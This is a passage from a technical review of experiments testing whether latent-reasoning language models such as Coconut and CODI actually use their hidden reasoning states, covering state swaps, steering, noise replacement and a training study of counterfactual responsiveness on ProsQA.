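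Cywinski and colleagues also checked whether the answer changed in the expected way. In the team problem, swapping in a fifth state that holds 20 should make the model answer 8 + 20 = 28. The model gave the expected answer much more often after such a swap than after a random replacement, and almost never when no state was replaced. They note that it still didn't switch very often. They changed only one latent state, and the question still pointed to the original answer. They describe the work as a short research sprint with preliminary results.

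Liang and Pan got a much stronger effect in their small CODI model. For the earlier example of 7, 4 and 3, where the answer is 38, a suitable donor would be 5, 4 and 3, with an intermediate result of 21 and an answer of 14. Swapping at the marker that opens the latent phase gave the donor's answer in 90.1% of cases, compared with 80.1% at the first latent state, 71.5% at the second, and nearly zero at later ones. The model has apparently used the intermediate result by then.

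Liang and Pan always used a donor and recipient with the same last number, because in this model the last number goes straight from the question to the answer without passing through the latent states. When they corrupted that number in the question, restoring the latent states from a correct run never repaired the answer. A donor with a different last number would have produced an answer that mixed the two problems, and a tester who expected the donor's answer would have recorded a failure.

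### Almost no transfer on ProsQA

Jin and colleagues swapped latent states between the original and edited questions in their 405 ProsQA pairs, in both directions and at three points in the training of a GPT-2 Coconut model. One experiment replaced the first two latent states, and another replaced all of them. Each changed 2 of 2,430 answers. Replacing a question's states with its own reproduced the normal output, and a check of the vectors confirmed that the replacements had been made.

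However, most of those swaps could not have changed the answer. If the model gives the same answer to both versions of a question, its states may carry the same conclusion in both runs. At the latest of the three checkpoints, the model answered the two versions differently in only 70 pairs, so only 140 swaps there could have transferred a different answer. Replacing all the states changed at most 2 of those 140 answers, so the result is still close to zero.

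Replacing only the first two states is a weak test because most of the edits change only the last link of a path with at least three links. If the model followed the path one link per state, such an edit would not change the categories in its first two states. At the earliest checkpoint, the model had only two latent states and wrote its remaining steps as text, so replacing all of its latent states was no more informative. The swap of all six states at the latest checkpoint is the most informative of these tests.

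This fits the earlier finding that Coconut's answers on ProsQA hardly depend on its latent states. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (2026) extends that finding to three sizes of SmolLM2, another family of small open models. Removing the latent states changed at most 1.0% of these models' predictions.

Models can still depend on latent states when solving graph problems. *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026) trained models on such problems with a different curriculum and then corrupted their latent states. If one state was left clean, the model could regenerate the later ones and reach its usual answer. When that state was corrupted too, the model no longer reached that answer.

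### Combining one question with another's reasoning

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models*, added a short prefix to each arithmetic problem, optimised to make the model answer incorrectly without changing the problem itself. They tested each problem with and without the prefix, pairing each version with its own reasoning and with the reasoning from the other version. The table shows accuracy for Qwen3-0.6B, which writes its reasoning, and for five latent reasoning models. "Clean" means without the prefix.

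| Model | Clean question, clean reasoning | Clean question, misled reasoning | Misleading question, clean reasoning | Misleading question, misled reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B (written) | 70.67% | 35.33% | 70.33% | 32.33% |
| CODI | 56.00% | 33.00% | 25.67% | 2.67% |
| SIM-CoT | 42.67% | 10.67% | 23.67% | 0.67% |
| PCCoT | 48.33% | 25.00% | 30.33% | 0.33% |
| CoLaR | 27.33% | 1.00% | 25.33% | 0.00% |
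| RoT | 24.33% | 23.67% | 1.00% | 0.67% |

CoLaR's accuracy depends almost entirely on the latent states it receives, while RoT's depends almost entirely on the question. CODI falls between them and loses about half its accuracy when given either a misleading question or misled states. A test of one latent reasoning model is therefore weak evidence about the others.

The fourth column is the most convincing because damage can't explain an improvement. With the misleading prefix still in the input, clean latent states raised CoLaR's accuracy from zero almost to its normal level. This could not have been predicted from how much the prefix changed the states. The average cosine similarity between latent states with and without the prefix was 0.89 for CoLaR, not far below RoT's 0.94.

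These swaps test whether the states carry the effect of a misleading prefix, but they don't show that the states hold the steps of the solution. Clean states that held only the correct answer would also restore accuracy.

Chen and colleagues ran the same experiment on image models by changing pixels too slightly for people to notice. On V\*, the benchmark about small details, LVR scored 72.00% on the original images whether it received clean latent states, misled ones or zeros. On the altered images, it scored 0% with all three. This agrees with the results of Li and colleagues' earlier interventions on image models. But the states had some effect on another benchmark, MMStar, where misled states or zeros lowered LVR's accuracy from 62% to 58%.

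Qwen2.5-VL-7B is a fairer comparison for LVR than Qwen3-0.6B, whose accuracy fell from 70.67% to 35.33% on a different task, while LVR's score was unchanged. LVR is built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which writes its reasoning. When Qwen2.5-VL-7B received misled reasoning, its accuracy on V\* fell from 42% to 25%. The result with altered images needs some caution because Chen and colleagues optimised the images to change the model's preference just before the latent states begin, which may favour a route that bypasses those states. The result with zeros on the original images doesn't have this problem.

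### Swaps between unrelated questions

A tester can also take the donor states from an unrelated question. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, testing four open models of seven or eight billion parameters on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. Each model had a version that writes its steps and a Coconut version with five latent states.

| Model | Written steps: accuracy before and after | Written steps: answers changed | Coconut: accuracy before and after | Coconut: answers changed |
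|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 8B | 62.8%, 43.4% | 52.8% | 60.9%, 61.0% | 17.9% |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 75.2%, 25.3% | 73.1% | 39.7%, 40.6% | 7.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2%, 37.3% | 62.3% | 71.3%, 69.9% | 11.4% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5%, 23.7% | 74.9% | 74.4%, 71.0% | 23.1% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the latent states have very little influence on the answer. That seems broadly right for these models, but accuracy makes the influence look smaller than it is. Almost 18% of Coconut's answers with LLaMA 3 changed, yet its accuracy barely moved because about as many answers became right as became wrong.

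The comparison with written steps is also uneven. On four-option questions, a model that copied the donor's answer would be right about 25% of the time and change about 75% of its answers. LLaMA 2 and Falcon came very close to both figures. Written steps often end by stating the answer, so these models may have copied a conclusion rather than followed the donor's reasoning. Zhang and colleagues had also fine-tuned all the models on PrOntoQA, a set of true-or-false questions about invented categories, so the Coconut versions may never have learned to store useful information about exam questions in their latent states.

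The answer format can matter as much as the method. Jin and colleagues trained two GPT-2 Coconut models on the same GSM8K problems, one to write the number and the other to choose between two lettered options. At the end of training, replacing all of a model's latent states with those from another question changed 93.23% of the written numbers but only 11.33% of the choices. Some of this gap is expected, because the two questions will have the same correct letter about half the time, so even a model that took its letter entirely from the states would change only about 50% of its choices. The observed 11.33% is still far below that, but neither experiment reports how often the new answer matched the other question's answer.

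### Changing one state at a time

*Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* set each of the six latent states in Coconut and CODI models to zero, one at a time, let the model recompute the later states, and counted how often the final answer changed. On GSM8K, the rate reached 10% to 20% or more for several models. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, it mostly stayed below 10%. Within a model, the rate varied by state and was often highest for the middle states.

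According to the paper, replacing states with zeros may distort its results. But in a Llama CODI model, the same states tended to matter most across six kinds of replacement, including averages and noise.

The model may rely on the six states together even if the rate for each one is low, because the others may make up for the missing one. In Aswal and colleagues' experiments on GSM8K, restoring a single latent state recovered much less of the original output than restoring all of them. Information can also skip states. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* measured how zeroing one state changed the probability the model would assign to the correct answer at each later state. In Coconut, the effect often went straight from an early state to the last one, whereas in written solutions it mainly passed from one step to the next. A tester who swaps only a middle state could therefore miss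 a result that bypasses it.

### Pushing a state in a chosen direction

Steering changes a state without needing a donor. The tester finds the average difference *v* between the hidden states for two kinds of example, such as positive and negative reviews, and adds a multiple of it to the current state:

new state = *h* + λ*v*

Huang and Qi (2026), in *When Steering Fails in Latent Reasoning*, steered written-reasoning and Coconut-style versions of two Llama models. They measured the probability of words expressing the target attitude minus the probability of words expressing the original one. In Llama-3.1-8B, with λ = 10, steering the written reasoning raised this margin by 5.20 percentage points for sentiment, 2.10 for politics and 1.50 for truthfulness. Steering the latent states raised it by only 0.15, 0.02 and 0.07 points, or 1% to 5% as much. The intervention did move the latent states,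 by 13.43 standard deviations along the measured direction on the politics task, compared with 11.93 for the written-reasoning version.

They also steered in both directions and calculated

gain = |Δ⁺ − Δ⁻| / (2λ)

where Δ⁺ and Δ⁻ are the changes in the margin after adding and subtracting the direction, scaled to length 1. This does the same job as a reverse swap. If steering merely damaged the model, both changes would tend to be similar and would cancel out. The gain was 26.6 to 70.2 times smaller for latent states than for written reasoning in Llama-3.1-8B, and 9.4 to 13.7 times smaller in Llama-2-7B.

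Huang and Qi suggest that changes get lost when the model switches from latent states to text. But they had trained both versions on ProsQA, a task that Coconut can do almost without its latent states, so the models may not have used those states when asked about politics either. A probe could still read the attitude from the latent states with high accuracy, which is another case of information that is present but has little effect.

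### The model can still use the question

The main objection to all these tests is that the recipient can still answer directly from its own question. When a swap puts the states for 9 sudokus into a run whose question has 8, the model might answer 70, the answer to its own question, because it never uses its latent states. It might also use them normally but recompute the answer when they conflict with the question. Jin and colleagues make this point about their own result and leave open what the states contain.

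Aswal and colleagues cite evidence that language models often have several internal mechanisms for the same behaviour, so a model can answer without its latent states and still be influenced by them when they are present. CODI seems to work this way on GSM8K, since restoring either the question's hidden states or the latent states recovered much of the original output.

Some swaps are still informative despite this objection. Liang and Pan's recipient also had its own numbers available, but it usually gave the donor's answer. A failed swap is therefore some evidence that the answer doesn't depend on the swapped states, and the evidence is stronger if removing the states also makes no difference, as on ProsQA.

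Measuring probabilities helps too. If a swap raises the probability of 75 from 1% to 30%, the model still answers 70, but the states clearly had an effect. Aswal and colleagues used a graded score of this kind in their experiments with restored states:

recovery = 1 − *D*(with restored states) / *D*(without them)

Here *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the output probabilities are from those in the original run. A recovery of 1 means the restored states bring back the original output completely, 0 means they have no effect, and a negative score means they push the output further from the original.

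### Blocking access to the question

A more direct approach is to stop the model from using the question after it has produced its latent states. *CASE* (2026) describes a suitable block for written reasoning. Each position in a model gives every earlier position an attention score, which controls how much information it takes from there. Setting the scores from the answer to the instruction to minus infinity reduces that flow to zero. With *h* for the hidden states at the reasoning positions, the paper proves that

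P(answer | instruction, *h*) = P(answer | *h*)

If the tester overwrites only the input at each latent position, the layers above can still take the number 8 from the question and pass it on to the answer. For latent states, the tester therefore also has to block attention from those positions to the question, or overwrite their hidden states at every layer. The tester has to do the same for the closing marker and any fixed words before the answer.

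The block can also break a model that does use its latent states. Liang and Pan's model needs the last number from the question, so blocking the whole question would ruin its answer even if the latent states were correct. It would be safer to block only the edited fact and any later positions that may have copied it. The tester should also run a self-swap with the block in place. If Carmen's original states no longer produce 70, a failed swap with the same block is little evidence that the model ignores its latent states.

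Cywinski and colleagues removed the numbers without blocking the question. For each template, they averaged the model's activations over 50 versions with different numbers, which kept the structure of the problem but obscured its values. The model almost never answered correctly from this average alone. Adding a problem's own latent states raised accuracy to about 20%, compared with 55% normally. Latent states averaged from other problems with the same intermediate values worked equally well, but those from problems with different values did not improve accuracy.

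This is good evidence that the intermediate values in the latent states can be enough to produce the answer. It is weaker evidence about how much the model normally relies on them, because the model had no other source for the numbers in this test. The missing 35 points may mean that the model usually takes some of what it needs from the question, or that the averaged activations were too unusual for it to work properly.

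A developer could instead train the model with part of the question hidden, as Viveiros and colleagues did by covering part of each picture. This training encourages the model to use its latent states, but it produces a different model, so the result doesn't show whether the original model used them.

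## A full study: graph questions followed through training

Jin and colleagues found that a GPT-2 Coconut model became more accurate during training while responding less to changes in the facts. They saved a copy of the model after every epoch (one pass through the training questions) and tested each copy on the same 405 pairs of original and edited ProsQA questions. They trained three other models for comparison: a CODI model, one that writes out its steps, and one that gives only the answer. They also overwrote the latent states at many points in training.

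### Scoring pairs of answers

In each pair, the correct answer is A for the original question and B for the edited one. In Tom's question, A is lempus and B is scrompus. Jin and colleagues label each pair with two letters, the model's answer to the original question followed by its answer to the edited one. O stands for any other answer.

- AB means that the model was right both times, so it followed the edit.
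- AA means that it was right about the original and then repeated the old answer.
- AO means that it was right about the original and then gave neither candidate.

Counterfactual responsiveness (CFR) is the share of originally correct answers that change to the new correct answer:

CFR = AB / (AB + AA + AO)

At epoch 48, when Coconut scored best on a separate set of validation questions, there were 65 AB pairs, 326 AA pairs and no AO pairs. The model had therefore answered 391 originals correctly, and its CFR was 65/391, or 16.6%. Choosing between the two candidates at random would have given a CFR of about 50%, so the model usually kept its old answer after the edit rather than guessing.

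Jin and colleagues also report contrast consistency, which divides AB by all 405 pairs and gives 16.0% here. Contrast consistency and CFR can differ a lot for a weak model. If a model answered only 100 originals correctly but followed the edit in each of those pairs, its CFR would be 100% and its contrast consistency about 25%. *Investigating a Benchmark for Training-set free Evaluation of Linguistic Capabilities* (2024) is a close precedent from reading comprehension and describes the same ratio under the name DICE.

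### Accuracy rises while responsiveness falls

The table follows the GPT-2 Coconut model through training. CFR is calculated from the published counts and accuracy.

| Epoch | Latent states | Accuracy on originals | AB | AA | CFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 53.8% | 172 | 16 | 78.9% |
| 10 | 1 | 67.9% | 198 | 42 | 72.0% |
| 15 | 2 | 79.5% | 220 | 41 | 68.3% |
| 16 | 3 | 83.7% | 128 | 157 | 37.8% |
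| 17 | 3 | 88.1% | 75 | 259 | 21.0% |
| 20 | 3 | 90.6% | 104 | 240 | 28.3% |
| 30 | 5 | 96.8% | 78 | 312 | 19.9% |
| 48 | 6 | 96.5% | 65 | 326 | 16.6% |

Between epochs 11 and 20, accuracy rose from 72.8% to 90.6% while CFR fell from 69.5% to 28.3%, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have seen steady improvement.

The largest single drop in CFR was 30.6 points (95% bootstrap interval 23.8 to 37.1), between epochs 15 and 16, when training replaced the third written step with a latent state. In two more training runs with different random starts, CFR fell by 45 and 39 points at the same point. In a Llama version with about one billion parameters, it fell by 42.3 points between epochs 6 and 9, a period that also included the change from two latent states to three.

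The other models' CFRs, each at its best validation epoch, were very different:

- 72.5% for the model that writes its steps
- 3.8% for CODI
- 0.3% for the answer-only model, or one pair out of 325

The model with written steps answered 75.6% of the original questions correctly, far fewer than Coconut, but it followed the edit in 222 pairs, compared with 65 for Coconut.

CODI responded weakly from its earliest saved copies, in both its GPT-2 and Llama versions. Coconut and CODI therefore differed earlier in training but ended with similar results, and testing only the finished models would have missed this difference. The CODI result needs some caution, though, because Jin and colleagues had to adapt CODI to ProsQA and didn't check their version on the tasks its developers used.

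### The early responses probably came from written steps

Coconut's high CFR at the start doesn't show that its latent states once followed the problem. At epoch 5 it had no latent states. At epoch 15 it had two, but every solution in the test has at least three steps, so the model still had to write the last step, which is the step most of the edits change.

The results by path length support this explanation. When training moved to three latent states, CFR fell most on questions with three-step solutions, which no longer had any written steps, and less on questions with longer solutions. For the model that always writes its steps, CFR stayed near 70% at every path length.

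Jin and colleagues then tested whether the drop came from the change of stage or from more training. They kept the model at two latent states for six extra epochs, and CFR stayed between 64% and 69%. In the first epoch with three latent states, CFR fell from 65% to 44%, and from 63% to 25% on three-step questions. Delaying the change of stage also delayed the drop, so longer training alone can't explain it.

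Another possible cause was restarting the optimizer, the part of the training program that adjusts the model's weights. Coconut's training code does this at every epoch. But when the number of latent states stayed the same from one epoch to the next, CFR changed by an average of only +0.4 points. Restarts alone therefore don't cause the decline, though they could still add to the effect of a transition.

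As the earlier checks suggested, the finished model may find its answer while it reads the question. *The Illusion of Superposition?* found that, on ProsQA questions with five-step solutions, the final answer dominated the projected states of a GPT-2 Coconut model from the first reasoning position. In a model that reasoned in written steps, the final answer dominated only at the end.

Finding the answer early wouldn't by itself make a model miss the edit. The model may also be using a shortcut, and Hao and colleagues generate the questions in a way that allows one. Their program builds each network from two starting points, which produces two families. The correct answer descends only from the named individual, and the wrong candidate belongs to the second family. They balance the sizes of the families to discourage shortcuts, but a model could still answer correctly by rejecting whichever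 candidate has links to the second family.

This rule would fail in the same way Coconut does. After the edit "Every brimpus is a scrompus", Tom is a scrompus. But the question still includes "Every rorpus is a scrompus", which links scrompus to the second family, so the rule would still give lempus. Jin and colleagues don't test for this rule, so it is only one possible explanation.

### Edits that keep the answer

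A low CFR could also mean that any edit to the question confuses the model. To check this, Jin and colleagues looked for a second edit to each question that changes one statement but not the answer. They found one for 345 of the 405 questions. The table compares accuracy after the two kinds of edit on those 345 questions.

| Edit | Epoch 15 | Epoch 16 | Epoch 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the answer | 79.42% | 86.67% | 96.81% |
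| Changes the answer | 62.61% | 43.19% | 20.87% |

At epoch 48, the model answered 96.81% of questions correctly when the edit kept the answer, about the same as on the original questions. This rules out a general failure on edited questions, which should have lowered accuracy after both kinds of edit.

The model's score of about 96% when the answer stays the same doesn't rule out that it ignores the edits, because a model that overlooked every edit would score about the same. When the answer changes to B, such a model would be right only where it had wrongly chosen B on the original question, which happened in 14 of the full 405 pairs, or 3.5%. The model was actually right in 20.87% of these cases, so some edits do affect its answer, but the overall pattern is much closer to ignoring edits than to following them.

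The model may also detect the edits but have more difficulty with the new questions. Jin and colleagues accept that their control can't rule this out. The edited questions are at least answerable, since the model with written steps follows most of the edits.

The 345 irrelevant edits are imperfect because 59 of them change the length of the shortest path to the answer, which may also change the required steps and therefore the hidden states. The other 286 keep the length the same.

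### Replacing the latent states with noise

Jin and colleagues replaced all of Coconut's latent states with random noise of the same length and measured the share of answers that changed, called the output change rate (OCR). On ProsQA, OCR fell from 13.9% at epoch 6 to 6.5% at epoch 15 and 0.0% at epoch 48. CODI's OCR also fell towards zero.

The effect of noise shrank over this period even though the number of latent states it replaced grew from one to six. Replacing only the first state gave the same trend. OCR fell from 4.0% at epoch 15 to zero at epoch 48 on original questions, and from 7.9% to 0.5% on edited ones.

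Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?*, found much the same with far stronger noise. Their Llama Coconut model scored 99.4% on ProsQA with or without the noise, and their GPT-2 CODI model scored 80.8% in both cases. GPT-2 Coconut scored 97.8% without noise. With noise, they report 89.0% in one table and 97.8% in another. Both figures are well above the 50% expected from guessing. The same noise cut the accuracy of models that write out their steps to almost zero.

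OCR and CFR both fell during training, but at different times. Between epochs 15 and 16, CFR dropped by 30.6 points while OCR only went from 6.5% to 6.2%. In one of the additional runs, OCR rose slightly between those epochs. The latent states already had little influence before CFR dropped, which is further evidence that the earlier responses came from written steps.

Jin and colleagues looked for a closer link in individual questions. They took 68 pairs that changed from AB at epoch 15 to AA at epoch 16 and were still AA at epoch 48. For each pair, they measured how much noise reduced the model's preference for its chosen answer, defined as the difference in log probability between the two candidates. On the edited questions, this effect shrank by 1.12 between epochs 15 and 16, with a 95% interval of 0.14 to 1.57. But it also shrank in 41 pairs that were AB at both epoch 15 and epoch 48,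 so the decline isn't specific to questions on which the model stopped following the edit.

### Two answer formats for GSM8K

The trend depends on the task and the answer format. Jin and colleagues trained two GPT-2 Coconut models on GSM8K, one to choose between two options and the other to write the number. The table shows how often each model's answers changed at the start and end of Coconut training.

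| What replaces the latent states | Two options: epoch 4 | Two options: epoch 25 | Written number: epoch 4 | Written number: epoch 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 31.6% | 10.1% | 64.1% | 87.4% |
| States from another question | 33.3% | 11.3% | 88.7% | 93.2% |

During training, the latent states' influence fell in the two-option model and rose in the other. Chance matches explain part of the gap between the formats, but they don't explain the opposite trends, because each format's number of options stays the same throughout training.

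Swapping in latent states from another question is a better test here than removing or randomising them, as results for the latent reasoning model RoT in *CALR* (2026) illustrate. Removing or randomising RoT's states cut its accuracy from 43% to 1%, but with states from another question it still scored 42%. RoT therefore needs states of a familiar kind, but they don't have to come from the question it is answering. When the GPT-2 model writes its GSM8K answers as numbers, by contrast, using another question's states changes almost all the answers, so the content of the states seems to matter.

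The two-option model may not need to calculate the answer. It chose correctly on 86.8% of validation problems, while the other model wrote the correct number on 35.6%. If a model calculated the answer correctly on 35.6% of problems and picked an option at random on the rest, it would score about 68%. The higher score suggests that the two-option model can often reject the wrong option by some easier method, though it may also have learned the arithmetic better.

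Jin and colleagues don't claim that the answer format alone caused the difference. The two models started from different written-reasoning models, and the two-option problems also include wrong answers that might serve as clues.

### Training the latent states on the missing steps

Coconut stops responding to edits in the question when latent states replace written steps. Ordinary Coconut training gives those states no target of their own, and Jin and colleagues therefore tried adding one.

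The new training asks each latent state to predict the category reached by the step it replaced. For Tom, the three targets are terpus, brimpus and lempus. To keep this simple, the method uses only the first token of each category:

loss = −[Σ log p(*x*ₜ | earlier input) + Σ log p(*c*ⱼ | *h*ⱼ)] / (|*T*| + *m*)

The first sum covers the set *T* of remaining text tokens *x*ₜ, as in ordinary Coconut training. The second covers the *m* replaced steps, where *h*ⱼ is the latent state for step *j* and *c*ⱼ is its target token. In a sample of 3,000 training questions, 17% of the targets shared their first token with another category in the same question, so the signal is sometimes ambiguous.

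A second method, stage replay, mixes in training examples from earlier stages so that the model keeps training on written steps. The table shows results for runs that started from the epoch 5 copy and followed a shortened schedule. In the last two columns, the model used only two latent states and could write the later steps.

| Training | Accuracy, all latent | CFR, all latent | Accuracy, two latent | CFR, two latent |
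|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 89.6% | 10.1% | 89.5% | 10.1% |
| Targets for latent states | 95.6% | 29.6% | 84.6% | 27.4% |
| Stage replay | 91.7% | 9.3% | 83.6% | 53.2% |
| Both | 95.8% | 28.2% | 88.0% | 55.5% |

Adding targets raised the final CFR from 10% to 30% and improved accuracy. The CFR gain was 19.5 points, with a 95% interval of 15.4 to 23.7. Results were similar in runs that started from epoch 15, where CFR rose from 13.3% to 29.2%.

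This is an improvement, but 30% is still below chance and far below the 72.5% for written steps. It's also unclear why the targets help. The last target is the first token of the answer, so the model may have learned to find the answer better without tracking the earlier steps. Jin and colleagues report accuracy and responsiveness for these runs but don't decode or replace the new latent states, which would help answer this.

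Stage replay helped only when the model could write some steps. Standard training gave almost the same results with two latent states as with six, probably because the model no longer wrote the remaining steps. Cui and colleagues saw this in their Coconut model, which often went straight to the answer when they gave it fewer latent states.

Cui and colleagues had already tried a related remedy. They mixed in examples from earlier stages and, early in training, scored only the next step instead of all the remaining text. With both changes, noise cut accuracy on ProsQA from 93.6% to 4.4%, but with only one of them, accuracy under noise stayed above 93%. The combined method clearly made the model depend on its latent states in some way. But 4.4% is far below chance on a two-choice task, so noise probably stopped the model from naming either candidate. As with RoT, showing that the content of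 the states matters would require a test with states from another question.

### Which parts of the test the study completes

| Part of the test | What Jin and colleagues did |
|---|---|
| Check that states differ between questions | Reported no similarity scores |
| Check that the model uses its states | Replaced them with zeros, averages and noise throughout training |
| Write constraint edits | Made 405, each checked by a solver |
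| Write irrelevant edits | Made 345 that keep the answer, though some may change the steps |
| Measure how far the states move | Reported no distances |
| Check what the states contain | Did not decode them |
| Check that the answer depends on the changed states | Swapped states within pairs, with almost no effect |

The study reports no distance between the hidden states for original and edited questions, so it doesn't measure selectivity. The contrast between 96.81% and 20.87% concerns only the answers. The hidden states might update correctly after a constraint edit without affecting the answer, or they might not change at all.

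Jin and colleagues could find out without training anything new, by running the saved models on the 345 matched questions and recording how far the states move after each edit. For the finished GPT-2 model on ProsQA, the most useful states to record would be those at the end of the question, since adding noise to the latent states changed none of its answers.

Another limitation is that Jin and colleagues edited the facts only in ProsQA, where the finished model hardly uses its latent states. They made no constraint edits on GSM8K with written numbers, where the model does use these states and a selectivity test is therefore most promising.

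The results come from two small models, GPT-2 with 124 million parameters and Llama with about one billion. The two extra training runs cover only GPT-2 Coconut on ProsQA and stop at epoch 25, so they confirm the sharp drop in CFR but not the final 16.6%. Every other training history comes from a single run. Jin and colleagues tested the new training methods only with GPT-2 on ProsQA, and they describe that part as a proof of concept.
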